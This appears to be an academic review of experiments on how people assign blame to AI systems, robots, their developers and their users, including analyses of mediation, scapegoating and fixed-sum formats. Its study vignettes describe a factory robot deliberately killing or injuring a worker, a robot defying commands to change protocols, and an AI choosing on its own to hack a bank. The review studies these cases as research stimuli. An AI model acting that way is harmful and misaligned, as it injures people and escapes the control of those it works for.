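People usually blame a machine more when they see more agency in it. The effect of perceived feeling is harder to predict. Typecasting implies that people will blame a machine less if it seems able to suffer. The opposing argument is that an unfeeling machine is a poor target for blame, because only a being with feelings can grasp what it has done to others, regret it or suffer for it.

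Studies of AI mostly fit the second prediction, since people who see more feeling in a machine tend to hold it more responsible. But most participants saw very little feeling in the machine, and the link may be unrelated to remorse or punishment.

### The case for each prediction

In a study by Gray and Wegner that directly varied the capacity to suffer, 78 people read about two men who were alike except that Michael was genetically sensitive to pain and Jeffrey was less sensitive. The men stole a car together, and readers rated which of them bore more responsibility, from 1 (definitely Michael) through 4 (can't decide) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey). The average was 4.41, slightly toward Jeffrey.

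Sensitivity to pain has no obvious bearing on car theft, so this result supports typecasting. But the shift is small, and readers had to compare two men who differed in only one way, which may have prompted them to use that difference. Both men were also ordinary adults who could presumably feel guilt. How people judge someone who feels more pain than usual may be a poor guide to how they judge an AI that may feel nothing.

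Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) set out the opposing argument in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They draw on Himma (2009), who argued that it makes no sense to praise or censure something without inner experience, however sophisticated its computations. On this view, punishment has to produce an unpleasant state of mind, and censure suits only beings that can feel states such as pride or shame. They also cite Bigman and Gray (2018), who treat empathy as a core element of moral judgement. This is the same Gray who proposed typecasting.

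These reasons support different conclusions. If a machine cannot suffer, punishing it may be pointless, but it could still be at fault. If it cannot understand suffering in others, it may not be at fault. Himma's argument is also about whom people should blame, and the anger at Stanford's formula suggests that people do not always assign blame that way.

Typecasting mainly concerns pain and pleasure, while the opposing argument relies on empathy, shame and remorse. A being could have one kind of feeling without the other, so both predictions could be correct. Most questionnaires combine the two kinds in a single experience score.

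### A factory robot that harms on purpose

Sullivan and Fosso Wamba ran three experiments with online participants in the United States. In each, participants read about Lucy, who maintains machines at a car parts factory, and George, a robot that welds plates onto truck bumpers. The stories describe George as highly intelligent and able to learn from its surroundings and recognise faces and voices.

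In the first experiment, with 276 people, George crushes Lucy's head and kills her. One group read that George hit her intentionally after learning it could work faster without her. Another read that it malfunctioned and hit her by accident, and a control group read no explanation. In the second experiment, with 186 people, George cuts Lucy's finger, again either intentionally or because of a malfunction, and she soon returns to work.

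The third experiment, with 151 people, had no human victim. George stops taking Lucy's commands, either intentionally or because of a malfunction, and changes the factory's work protocols. The company loses several big orders and about 20% of its profit for the quarter.

Participants then rated George's agency and experience. The blame score combined three questions, on whether George deserved blame, moral condemnation and punishment.

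| Mean rating of George (1–7), accident / intentional | Lucy dies | Lucy's finger is cut | Company loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.76 / 5.53 | 4.99 / 5.49 | 5.42 / 5.75 |
| Experience | 1.82 / 2.65 | 1.94 / 2.82 | 2.11 / 2.36 |
| Blame | 2.93 / 4.35 | 2.00 / 4.30 | 2.37 / 3.57 |

Intent raised blame every time. When Lucy was the victim, it also raised both perceived agency and perceived experience. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba then included both perceptions in a mediation analysis. In the first experiment, the estimated effect through experience was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14), and the estimated effect through agency was −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.02). They had converted blame to a logarithmic scale, so these figures are not points on the original scale. Only the interval for experience lies entirely above zero. The second experiment gave the same pattern, as did a separate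 question in both experiments about how severely to punish George.

This seems to contradict Dawtry and Callan, who found that the label "robot" raised blame partly through perceived agency while leaving perceived experience near zero, but the two studies measured agency differently. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba asked whether George could remember things, recognise someone, reason and communicate. They did not ask about self-control, planning or telling right from wrong, which matter more for blame, whereas Dawtry and Callan did ask about self-control. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's participants had also already read in the story that George could learn and recognise people. The null result for agency is therefore weak evidence on whether people blame a machine more when they think it controls its own actions.

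The experience score has a similar problem. It covered being conscious, feeling calm, embarrassed or happy, experiencing pleasure, having a personality and getting angry, but not feeling pain, which is the most relevant to typecasting. A robot that deliberately crushes the person slowing it down could easily seem angry. Participants may have blamed George more because its apparent feelings gave it a motive, without thinking about whether it could feel remorse.

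In the first experiment, the intentional version also ended with a sentence saying it was unclear whether George felt remorse, which could have led readers to imagine that George had feelings. The second experiment left out that sentence and had a similar result, so the sentence is unlikely to be the main explanation.

When the company was the victim, intent raised blame by 1.2 points but perceived experience by only 0.25, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba therefore did not run a mediation analysis. They suggest that people see a mind in a machine when it threatens a human but not when it reduces a company's profit. The violence may also have mattered, since George attacks Lucy in the first two stories but only disobeys her in the third. Either way, people can blame a machine more for an intentional harm without seeing noticeably more feeling in it, as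 the path model would predict.

Participants rated George's mind after reading what it had done, so their blame may have influenced those ratings. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba propose the opposite causal order but acknowledge this possibility.

George seemed to have more feelings after a deliberate attack, whereas typecasting would suggest that he should seem to have fewer. In another of Gray and Wegner's studies, 42 people read about a man who led a company's move to polluting policies and a colleague who only went along with it. They thought the leader would feel slightly less pain than the colleague if someone spilled hot coffee on both men.

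In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), an immoral act by an AI assistant lowered the moral patiency that people attributed to it, which seems to support typecasting. But moral patiency is different from perceived feeling. A person could see rage in a violent robot and also think that it deserves less protection.

Participants who saw more feeling in George blamed the company and developers only slightly less, if at all; the strongest correlation was −0.16. In every experiment, participants blamed the developers most, then the company, then George. When George killed Lucy intentionally, the average blame was 6.13 for the developers, 5.33 for the company and 4.35 for George.

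Sullivan and Fosso Wamba recommend that companies promote an AI's agentic features because perceived agency did not contribute to blame in their data. That advice goes beyond their evidence. Their questions about agency mostly covered competence, and other experiments have found that people blame a machine more when it is called autonomous or described as choosing to commit a crime.

### Losing money with a robot partner

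George's part in each harm was clear. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) instead studied a failure that participants could blame on either themselves or their partner. The data came from 48 people in Japan, all in their twenties, who played a game for money with each of three partners: a woman, a small robot called Sota, and a computer.

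In each of ten rounds, both players chose either to ask for more money or to give way. If only one asked, that player received 100 yen and the other received 20. If both gave way, neither received anything, and if both asked, each lost 10 yen. The researchers told participants that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average. This was false, and the partners' choices were randomized in advance, so every participant earned less than 500 yen.

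Afterwards, participants rated how much they and their partner had each caused the shortfall, and how responsible each was for it. The researchers subtracted each participant's self-rating from their rating of the partner. They found the following correlations between these differences and how much mind participants saw in the partner after the game.

| Partner | Experience and cause | Experience and responsibility | Agency and cause | Agency and responsibility |
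|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.26 |
| Robot | 0.18 | 0.34 | −0.40 | −0.43 |
| Computer | 0.14 | 0.28 | −0.12 | −0.23 |

After correcting for the number of tests, three of these correlations were statistically significant, all for the robot. People who saw more feeling in the robot held it more responsible, while people who saw more agency in it thought it had contributed less to the failure and held it less responsible.

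Kawai and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of linked regression equations describing how some variables might influence others. Without constants and error terms, the model that best fitted the robot data has two equations:

cause = a × agency

responsibility = b × cause + c × experience

Here a is negative, while b and c are positive. The first equation means that participants who saw the robot as more capable thought it had caused less of the shortfall. The second means that they held the robot more responsible if they thought it had caused more of the shortfall. It also means that, among participants who agreed on how much the robot had contributed, those who saw more feeling in it tended to hold it more responsible.

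The negative effect of agency contrasts with the experiments on labels and choices, where the stories made it clear what the machine had done. Here participants had to work out who had played badly, and a partner that seemed good at planning and remembering was a less likely suspect. They generally blamed themselves more than the robot, rating their own responsibility at 4.33 on average and the robot's at 3.02, on a scale from 1 to 7. Perceived agency may therefore reduce blame while people are still deciding whether a machine made a mistake, and increase it once they know that it did.

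Kawai and colleagues suggest that experience had this effect because people saw the robot's choices as selfish and driven by its emotions. They also suggest that a robot with feelings may make people uneasy and therefore harsher. Neither explanation requires people to believe that the robot could feel remorse. The result is harder to interpret because the experience score included the capacity for morality, which in this sample grouped with experience instead of agency. Some of the apparent effect of feeling could therefore come from participants who thought the robot knew right from wrong.

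The model is also less secure than its good fit suggests. The researchers decided in advance which variables could influence which, then used data from the same 48 people to remove weak links. They did not let experience affect perceived cause, or agency directly affect responsibility. The correlation between experience and responsibility was not significant for the computer, but at 0.28 it was too close to the robot's 0.34 to show that feeling matters for robots and not for computers.

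### Varying agency and feeling separately

Neither study varied perceived feeling directly. Zhang and colleagues did so by describing the machine Alice in four ways, but they measured wrongness instead of blame.

Their final equations, with ratings again running from 0 to 1, show how far judgements of each kind of machine differ from judgements of a human:

human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention

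high-agency machine: wrongness = 0.198 + 0.215 × harm + 0.222 × intention + 0.310 × harm × intention

low-agency machine: wrongness = 0.198 + 0.380 × harm + 0.222 × intention

For a severe accident, with harm at 1 and intention at 0, predicted wrongness is 0.37 for a human, 0.41 for a high-agency machine and 0.58 for a low-agency one. Seeing more agency in the machine therefore made people judge the accident less harshly, because they gave less weight to the harm alone. To compare the equations as a whole, the researchers calculated the average gap between human and machine across all levels of harm (H) and intention (I):

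D = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ |W_human(H, I) − W_machine(H, I)| dH dI

The gap was 0.068 for low-agency machines and 0.030 for high-agency ones, so describing Alice as more agentic more than halved it.

Experience does not appear in the final equations because its estimated effects were unstable. In one version of the analysis, describing Alice as having feelings increased the weight people gave to harm by 0.089. In a second, which adjusted for differences between participants, the estimate was −0.127 and no longer statistically significant. The final equations include only effects that were significant in both versions. The study therefore did not find a reliable effect of experience, which is weaker than showing that experience has no effect.

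It also doesn't settle the dispute about blame. A description could raise blame for an unfeeling machine without making people weigh harm and intention as they do for humans. Zhang and colleagues suggest that guilt, regret and remorse might affect moral judgement in ways that a general measure of experience doesn't capture. They had checked their descriptions with questions about fear, awareness and personality, which don't measure those emotions.

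### Feeling and moral agency in real systems

The survey of 14 real AI systems provides further evidence. Ladak and colleagues used two main models to estimate the relation between perceived mind and moral agency. One used only the ratings of AIs. The other also included the ratings of people, animals, objects and other entities, and let the slope differ for AIs.

| Change in moral agency for each extra point | Agency | Experience |
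|---|---|---|
| AIs, model with AIs only | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| AIs, model with all entities | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Other entities, model with all entities | 0.42 | −0.01 |

For AIs, how strongly experience relates to moral agency depends heavily on which entities the statistical model includes. The slope for experience is almost as steep as the slope for agency when the model includes only AIs, but less than a third as steep when it includes all entities. Adding familiarity with AI to the AI-only model left both estimates unchanged.

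Even the larger estimate, a slope of 0.26, predicts only small differences in moral agency between AIs. On average, respondents rated the robotic puppy Jennie 12 points higher on experience than the Roomba, the widest gap between any two AIs. At that slope, the predicted difference in moral agency is about 3 points, while the actual moral agency ratings ranged over 31 points.

Ladak and colleagues suggest that feeling may matter more for AIs because people think AIs lack it. This could reconcile the two arguments. People might need to see some feeling in a being before they regard it as a proper target for blame, but once they see a lot, extra sensitivity to pain might make it seem more like a victim. Blame would then rise with perceived feeling at first and later fall. Most AIs would be in the range where blame rises, and Gray and Wegner's two car thieves in the range where it falls. This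 is a conjecture, because these studies include almost no AIs that people see as having a lot of feeling.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different measures under the same names.

| Study | What the experience score covered | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Wegner (the two car thieves) | Sensitivity to pain, varied in the text | Which man was more responsible |
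| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba | Consciousness, personality and several emotions, but not pain | Blame, condemnation and punishment |
| Kawai and colleagues | Pain, fear and nine other capacities, including morality | Responsibility compared with one's own |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fear, awareness and personality | Wrongness of the act |
| Ladak and colleagues | Pain and pleasure | Moral agency in general |

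Floor effects also limit these studies. George's average experience rating never rose above 2.82 on the seven-point scale, even after a deliberate attack, so the studies cannot show what would happen if an AI seemed fully able to suffer.

Perceived agency and perceived experience also tend to rise together, though the correlations were weaker in Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's experiments (0.28, 0.22 and 0.24) than in Joo's data. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of beliefs about AI consciousness, notes that perceived mental capacities are associated with greater willingness to protect an AI in some studies and with more blame in others. Someone who generally sees more mind in machines could show both tendencies.

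Statistical adjustment helps only if the questions measure each perception well. If an agency score leaves out self-control, for instance, it will understate how much agency people perceive when they credit a robot with both self-control and emotion. Their experience scores will still reflect the emotion, so the analysis may attribute to feeling an effect that comes from self-control.

Experiments that vary the description do not entirely solve this problem. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that telling people an AI is sentient also leads them to see it as more autonomous. Varying intent has the opposite drawback, because an intentional attack can lead people to see feelings that the description did not mention. Harm alone may not have this effect. Kawai and colleagues found no overall change in perceived experience between the start and end of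 their game, although the participants lost little and the robot's intentions were unclear.

### Designs that could settle the question

A better experiment would describe an AI's feelings before participants learn of any harm, as Dawtry and Callan did with a military robot's agency. Researchers could vary agency and feeling separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, but ask about blame and punishment on separate scales. They would also need to check whether describing feeling changed perceived agency. If it did, they could state in every version how much control the AI had and adjust the wording until agency ratings matched.

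Such an experiment should also separate pain from moral emotions. It could compare AIs that can feel only pain, only guilt, both or neither. Typecasting predicts less blame for an AI that feels pain. The argument from remorse predicts more blame for an AI that can feel guilt. The argument that punishment must hurt predicts more support for punishing an AI that feels pain, but not necessarily more blame.

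Researchers could test whether people infer a motive from a robot's feelings by varying whether the harm was intentional or accidental. If people blame an emotional robot more because they think it acted out of anger or selfishness, describing its emotions should raise blame much more for an attack than for a malfunction. If they instead see it as a potential victim, the same description should lower blame in both cases.

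The hardest part is finding participants who see substantial feeling in an AI without being told to imagine it. Researchers could recruit people who already see feeling in a chatbot they use. But those users may be fond of the chatbot, and fondness could lower blame whether or not they think it can suffer, so the study would also need to measure attachment.

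## Whether blaming the AI takes blame away from its developers

When people blame an AI more, they may blame its developer less, or they may blame both more, since nobody has a fixed amount of blame to hand out. Joo calls a shift of blame from people to an AI "moral scapegoating" and looked for it by checking whether participants blamed any other party less as they blamed the AI more. Whether researchers find such a shift depends heavily on how they ask the question.

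### Dividing blame and rating it

In a fixed-sum allocation, respondents divide 100% of the blame among the parties. With independent ratings, they rate each party on its own scale, so every rating can rise at once.

Suppose the parties are an AI, a company, a programmer and the government, and Δ stands for the difference in a party's average share between two groups of respondents. A fixed-sum question then guarantees that

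ΔAI + Δcompany + Δprogrammer + Δgovernment = 0

If the AI's share of the blame is 4 points higher in one group, the combined share of the other three must be 4 points lower, even if respondents are just as angry with the company and are slightly annoyed with the AI as well. A fall in the others' combined share is therefore no evidence that people excuse them. The useful information is which of the three has a smaller share, and by how much.

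Independent ratings are a fairer test, because the company's rating falls only if respondents choose to lower it. But respondents can rate everyone near the top of the scale without thinking about who is more at fault, and they may still compare the parties. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which is about blame for authorities and their subordinates, suggests that people who judge only one party might blame it more than people who judge both.

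Each format resembles some real decisions. Jurors who divide fault for an injury must assign shares that add up to a fixed total. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used percentages to trace how blame that mock jurors first assigned to an AI moved to its user or victim. A customer deciding whether to leave a company has no such constraint and can be angry with both the company and its AI.

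### Who loses when people see a mind in the AI

Joo used both formats. In Study 1, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mind and divided responsibility, giving on average 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

| Share of responsibility | Correlation with perceived agency | Correlation with perceived experience |
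|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Programmer | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Company | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Government | 0.01 | 0.11 |

People who perceived more agency or more feeling in the AI gave it a larger share of the blame and the company a smaller one. When Joo combined the two perceptions into one score, each extra point was associated with a share about 3.8 percentage points larger for the AI and 3.0 points smaller for the company. The programmer's and the government's shares did not fall significantly.

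The published figures also show whose share shrank as the AI's grew. For each party, the expected change per extra point given to the AI is

slope = r × (SD of the party's share ÷ SD of the AI's share)

where r is the correlation between the two shares and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. The slope is −0.62 for the company, −0.21 for the government and −0.18 for the programmer. These add up to −1, as they must in this format. If people had taken the AI's share from the others in proportion, the company would have lost 0.38 and the programmer 0.44. The company therefore lost much more than a proportional amount, and the programmer much less.

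Joo suggests that companies' complex, opaque structures make their role easier to overlook, whereas a programmer who built an AI can hardly claim that it acted independently. The study did not test this explanation. The stories showed only the AI acting, so participants had to imagine what the company and the programmer had done. The findings are also correlational, so participants' judgments of blame may have influenced their ratings of mind.

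Study 2 varied the description of the AI and switched to independent ratings. Some participants read about an unnamed program, while others read about an AI with a name, height, age and hobbies. In the vaccine story, for example, the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes coffee and has a dog. The 163 participants gave 216 sets of ratings. The differences in the table are estimates from a statistical model, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the averages.

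| Rating of fault (1–7) | Plain AI | AI with a personality | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 0.66 (0.12 to 1.20) |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 0.33 (−0.05 to 0.71) |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 0.40 (−0.04 to 0.83) |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 0.12 (−0.33 to 0.57) |

Only the AI's rating rose significantly, but all four went up. Joo reports that this result fails to support the scapegoating hypothesis. I think it is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than that, because the interval for the company almost rules out a decrease. Dawtry and Callan also used independent ratings and found that calling a machine a robot did not change how much people blamed its human manager.

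When the same ratings are measured from the bottom of the scale and converted to shares of the total, the AI's share rises from 9.2% to 12.4% and the company's falls from 31.3% to 30.7%, even though participants rated the company as more at fault than before. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that the AI had taken blame from the company.

The wording of the question changed between studies, as well as the format. Joo asked for percentages of responsibility in Study 1 and asked how far each party was at fault in Study 2. A person can be responsible for a product without being at fault for what it did, so the wording may account for some of the difference in results.

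### A worked example from Joo's third study

Study 3 again measured blame in percentages, using a story in which every party except the government played a part. A tech company called Videy planned and funded an AI that selects videos for children, and complied with government policy. Hana, a programmer, developed the AI. The algorithm and Videy's AI management team made the final decisions about which videos were safe. A mother then found her three-year-old repeatedly watching a cartoon in which a woman is trapped in an escalator and bleeds.

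The AI had no name in one version, while in the other it was called Tony and was described as having "situational awareness", being able to make intentional decisions and liking to play the guitar. After exclusions, 101 people divided the responsibility. The last column of the table shows how responsibility would have been divided if the other parties had each lost it in proportion to their original share.

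| Share of responsibility (%) | Plain AI | Tony | Actual change | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8 | 10.2 | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| AI management team | 31.0 | 30.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Programmer | 22.5 | 25.4 | +2.8 | −1.1 |
| Company | 29.5 | 23.2 | −6.3 | −1.4 |
| Government | 11.2 | 11.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The AI's share of responsibility rose by 4.4 points and the programmer's by 2.8, while the company's fell by 6.3. These changes add up to zero apart from rounding. If we take these averages at face value, describing the AI as a person moved responsibility away from the company, but more than a third of what moved went to the programmer.

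The averages are imprecise, however. Joo used one-sided tests, which look for a change in only one direction, and got p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the description made no difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Conventional two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.08 and 0.09. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of −0.6 to 9.4 points for the AI's change and −13.5 to 1.0 for the company's. The programmer's rise is even less certain (−4.0 to 9.7).

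A one-sided test is reasonable for the AI, since Joo had predicted that its share of the blame would rise. It is harder to defend for the company, because Joo had predicted only that some other party would lose blame, and Study 3 included four that could. Study 1 had already suggested that it would be the company, which makes the result less likely to be due to chance, but Joo did not correct for testing several parties.

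The description also raised average ratings of both the AI's agency, from 2.76 to 3.50, and its experience, from 1.23 to 2.21, so the study cannot show which of them mattered. The claim that Tony could make intentional decisions may also have affected blame directly. Readers who accepted this as a fact about how the AI works would have reason to blame the AI more, even without picturing it as a guitarist.

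Study 1 does not settle which perception matters either, because the article appears to contain an error. When Joo analysed agency and experience separately, the coefficient for experience was 4.09 for the AI. Joo then reports the same coefficient, standard error and interval for the company, and states that perceived experience went with higher responsibility for it. That contradicts the correlation of −0.23 and the article's conclusion. The figures for the AI were probably copied by mistake. The correct coefficient for the company is probably negative, but the main text gives no usable estimate of its size.

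### Whether realistic wording has the same effect

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested wording closer to what people read in the news. Their participants read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version described systems that "think" and make decisions, and the other described them as mechanisms or as algorithms that companies use.

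Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for several harms. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. When the results for both kinds of technology were combined, the data favoured the hypothesis that human-like wording makes no difference to how people rank any of the three parties. The analysis of all five groups, including one that read warnings about catastrophic risks, covered 815 people.

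Rankings are another fixed format, since one party can move up only if another moves down. They can also hide small changes. In Joo's third study, the AI came last on average under both descriptions, so a ranking of the averages would have missed its gain. Hou and colleagues also asked about harms unrelated to the articles and did not measure how much mind participants saw in the systems. Their result suggests that a few pages of human-like language do not change who people think is most responsible for AI harms in general, but it does not rule out small shifts in blame for a particular system.

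### Adding a negligent developer

In Study 4, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their story about the hacked bank. They had 159 people rate the user, the AI and the developer on separate scales from 0 to 100.

In the version where Henry Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in security tests that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hack, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests. The developer expected users to supervise the AI, but Brown went grocery shopping while it worked.

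| Mean blame (0–100) | User orders the hack, no developer | User orders the hack, developer added | AI chooses the hack, no developer | AI chooses the hack, developer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 87.2 | 87.5 | 49.7 | 36.4 |
| AI | 47.1 | 49.2 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Developer | – | 77.8 | – | 82.2 |

Participants blamed the AI 19 points more when it chose the hack itself, but they did not blame the developer less. The developer's rating was about 4 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about 4 points lower to 13 points higher, so any drop in the developer's blame must be small compared with the AI's increase. Even when the AI made the choice, participants blamed the developer significantly more than the AI. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba also found that developers received the most blame for a factory robot's attack.

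This comparison does not isolate the effect of the AI's autonomy, because the developer's conduct changed too. Releasing a system despite a known danger seems worse than testing it too little, so the developer might have received less blame in the second version for that reason alone. The second version also had no malicious user, which may have led people to blame the developer more. Either change could have hidden an effect of autonomy.

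Participants rated the developer's foresight at 81 when it had seen the test results and at 62 when it had not tested properly, yet they blamed it about equally in both cases. This fits the path model, since the developer had a duty to test. A developer surprised by its AI's behavior may therefore have little excuse if proper testing would have revealed that behavior.

The table also shows how adding a developer affected blame for the user and the AI. When the AI chose the hack, the user's blame fell significantly, from 49.7 to 36.4, while the AI's fell from 73.8 to 68.5, which was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans. The user's blame fell even though the version with the developer also said that he had left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against him.

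The claim that the developer's presence affects only the blame given to humans is less secure. When Carro and Lagnado tested whether it changed the user's blame more than the AI's, they found no significant difference. They compared Study 4 with Study 2, but Study 1 is a closer match because, like Study 4, it doesn't mention Brown's political campaign. In Study 4, which included the developer, the user's blame was about 9 points lower than in Study 1 (36 versus 45) and the AI's was about 10 points lower (68 versus 78). On that comparison, a negligent developer reduces the AI's blame too.

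### When people hand control to a machine

In Carro and Lagnado's story, the developer's blame stayed level as the AI took over more of the decision. Research on vehicles and weapons suggests that a maker's blame can also rise. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared harms caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms caused by self-driving vehicles and robot soldiers. Participants blamed people who did the driving or fighting more than people who left it to a machine. When the drivers and soldiers were less involved, or did not know about the programming that led to the harm, participants shifted blame to the manufacturer and the tech company's executives.

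McManus and colleagues found this pattern both when participants rated each party's blame separately and when they divided a fixed total between the parties. The separate ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so that constraint cannot explain a rise in the manufacturer's rating. But the blame shifted between humans, depending on how much the driver or soldier did and knew. This does not show how a manufacturer's blame changes when people see more of a mind in its product.

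*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports a similar pattern for AI programs and robots. Participants held the supervisor of a fully autonomous system less responsible than the supervisor of a system under human control, but they held all the other associated parties that could be legally liable more responsible when the system was autonomous. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,647 people, who blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers when they had no details of the accident. Participants also put high blame on associated parties, such as the car company, when the car drove itself but not when a human drove, so blame for the car and blame for its maker rose together.

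One plausible reason is that people ask who could have prevented the harm. A driver who hands over control can no longer brake in time, so people next consider whoever decided how the car would brake. On this account, autonomy shifts blame from the driver to the developer, provided respondents are thinking about the developer at all.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which participants could not assign responsibility to the developer. Participants read that a two-member team at a bank, made up of either two people or a person and an AI, had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. They then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two teammates.

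In one study, 602 participants judged a team as outside observers. They gave an employee 51 to 54 points out of 100 when the partner was another person and about 65 when it was an AI. Across the four studies, the human received 7 to 14 more points with an AI partner than with a human one, even when participants imagined being that human. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and in the study that measured this perception, it accounted statistically for a little under half of the difference.

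These results fit the idea that people are less likely to blame an AI when they see little agency in it. They offer little evidence about whether blaming the AI takes blame away from its developer. A participant who mainly blamed the bank, or the firm that supplied the AI, could only assign that blame to one of the teammates, and the human may have seemed the closer match. Adding the supplier as a third option could considerably reduce the human's share of the blame, as adding a developer reduced the user's share in the bank hack.

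### Public failures and independent mistakes

Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used seven moral violations from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked mostly light-skinned winners. Some participants read a version with the violation, and others read a version without it. Those who read about the violation thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they did not think the organisation, the programmer or the users had.

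This seems to be evidence against scapegoating, since nobody else's rating went down when the AI's went up. But we would expect people to think worse of a company when its product does something racist than when the product works properly, and participants did not. They may have directed criticism at the AI that they would otherwise have directed at the company. To test this, researchers would need a third version in which the same biased result came from a human judge or an ordinary spreadsheet. Wrongness is also not quite the same as blame, and only 43.5% of participants who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred.

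Blaming an AI can reduce the blame on a human who makes a separate mistake alongside it. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied cases from driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted on their own. Across three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever party, human or machine, had broken a norm. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human.

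That resembles scapegoating, but the human in these cases works beside the machine and did not build it. If a surgeon and a surgical robot both contribute to an injury, the robot's error can partly explain the injury and so reduce the surgeon's blame. It does not reduce the manufacturer's blame in the same way, since a serious error by the robot may be evidence of a faulty design.

Even when people blame a human less and an AI more, the two changes may differ in size. *Intelligence brings responsibility* reports ratings of a driver and an AI assistant after a crash. When the assistant was active instead of switched off, the driver's responsibility rating fell by 28 points and the assistant's rose by 47. A question that asked people to divide a fixed total of responsibility between the two would have forced those changes to be equal.

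People also blame several parties when they answer in their own words. In the interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants criticised the person using the AI in every scenario, often for failing to understand its limits. Some blamed the programmer or developer as the source of anything the AI did. Participants who were more experienced users tended to blame poor prompting. Many could therefore call the AI's behaviour bad without excusing the people involved.

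### How much blame moves, and from whom

The two studies that give figures for both the AI and its makers suggest different answers depending on the format. In the table, "makers" means the developer or, in Joo's stories, the company and the people who built or managed the AI.

| Comparison | Format | AI | Makers | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, Study 2: AI with a personality or without | Independent ratings, 1–7 | +0.66 | Company +0.40, programmer +0.33 | Not rated |
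| Joo, Study 3: AI with a personality or without | Fixed sum, % | +4.4 | −4.3 in total (company −6.3, team −0.9, programmer +2.8) | Not rated |
| Carro and Lagnado, Study 4: AI chooses the hack or follows orders | Independent ratings, 0–100 | +19.3 | +4.5 | −51.1 |

When people divide a fixed total of responsibility, only the company's share falls noticeably, and even that drop is uncertain. Together, the company, its management team and the programmer receive 83% of the responsibility for the plain AI and 79% for Tony. They therefore keep about 95% of their original share, and the fixed total alone would have produced nearly all of the small loss. The division among them may still matter, because a company that can direct attention to a named programmer benefits even if the makers as a group do not.

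When people rated each party's blame independently, neither study found that the developers lost blame. The user's blame fell by 51 points, although much of that drop reflects what he asked the AI to do. So when an AI seems to decide for itself, this excuses the person who gave it the task much more than the company that built it.

The studies also differ in how the developer behaved. Joo's company followed the rules, while Carro and Lagnado's developer was plainly negligent in both versions of the story. People may excuse a company more readily when it has no clear fault, and a lifelike AI could then give them something else to blame. A study could test this by describing the same harm with a careful or a careless developer and, for each developer, varying only the AI's apparent agency. One group would divide blame by percentage, and another would rate each party separately. If the careful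 developer also received less blame in the separate ratings when the AI seemed to have more agency, the drop could not be explained by percentages having to add up to 100.

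## Who absorbs the AI's share of blame when the law cannot hold it liable

Participants in an experiment can be allowed to assign blame to an AI system, but a court cannot hold one liable, because AI systems are not legal persons, as people and companies are, and only legal persons can owe damages. Jurors who think an AI was 15% at fault for a loss must therefore assign that 15% to someone else. If they add it to the share of the company behind the AI, or of the person who used it, that party owes more. If they add it to the victim's share, the victim recovers less.

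Real verdicts don't show which of these happens, because the AI never appears on the verdict form. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had mock jurors divide the fault twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it. They use the term "blame leakage" when some of the AI's share goes to the user or the victim instead of to the company that deployed it.

### The AI as one of four parties

The 199 participants lived in the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree. Before seeing any cases, they learned a simplified legal definition of fault. Conduct counted as fault only if a reasonably careful party would not have acted that way, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and a reasonable observer could have foreseen that kind of harm. A surgeon who operates with unwashed hands meets all three conditions if the patient then dies of an infection.

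Each participant judged two of four cases. In every case, the victim suffered a $100,000 loss and sued both Z Inc., which had developed and deployed an AI system named GenAIZ, and the system's user.

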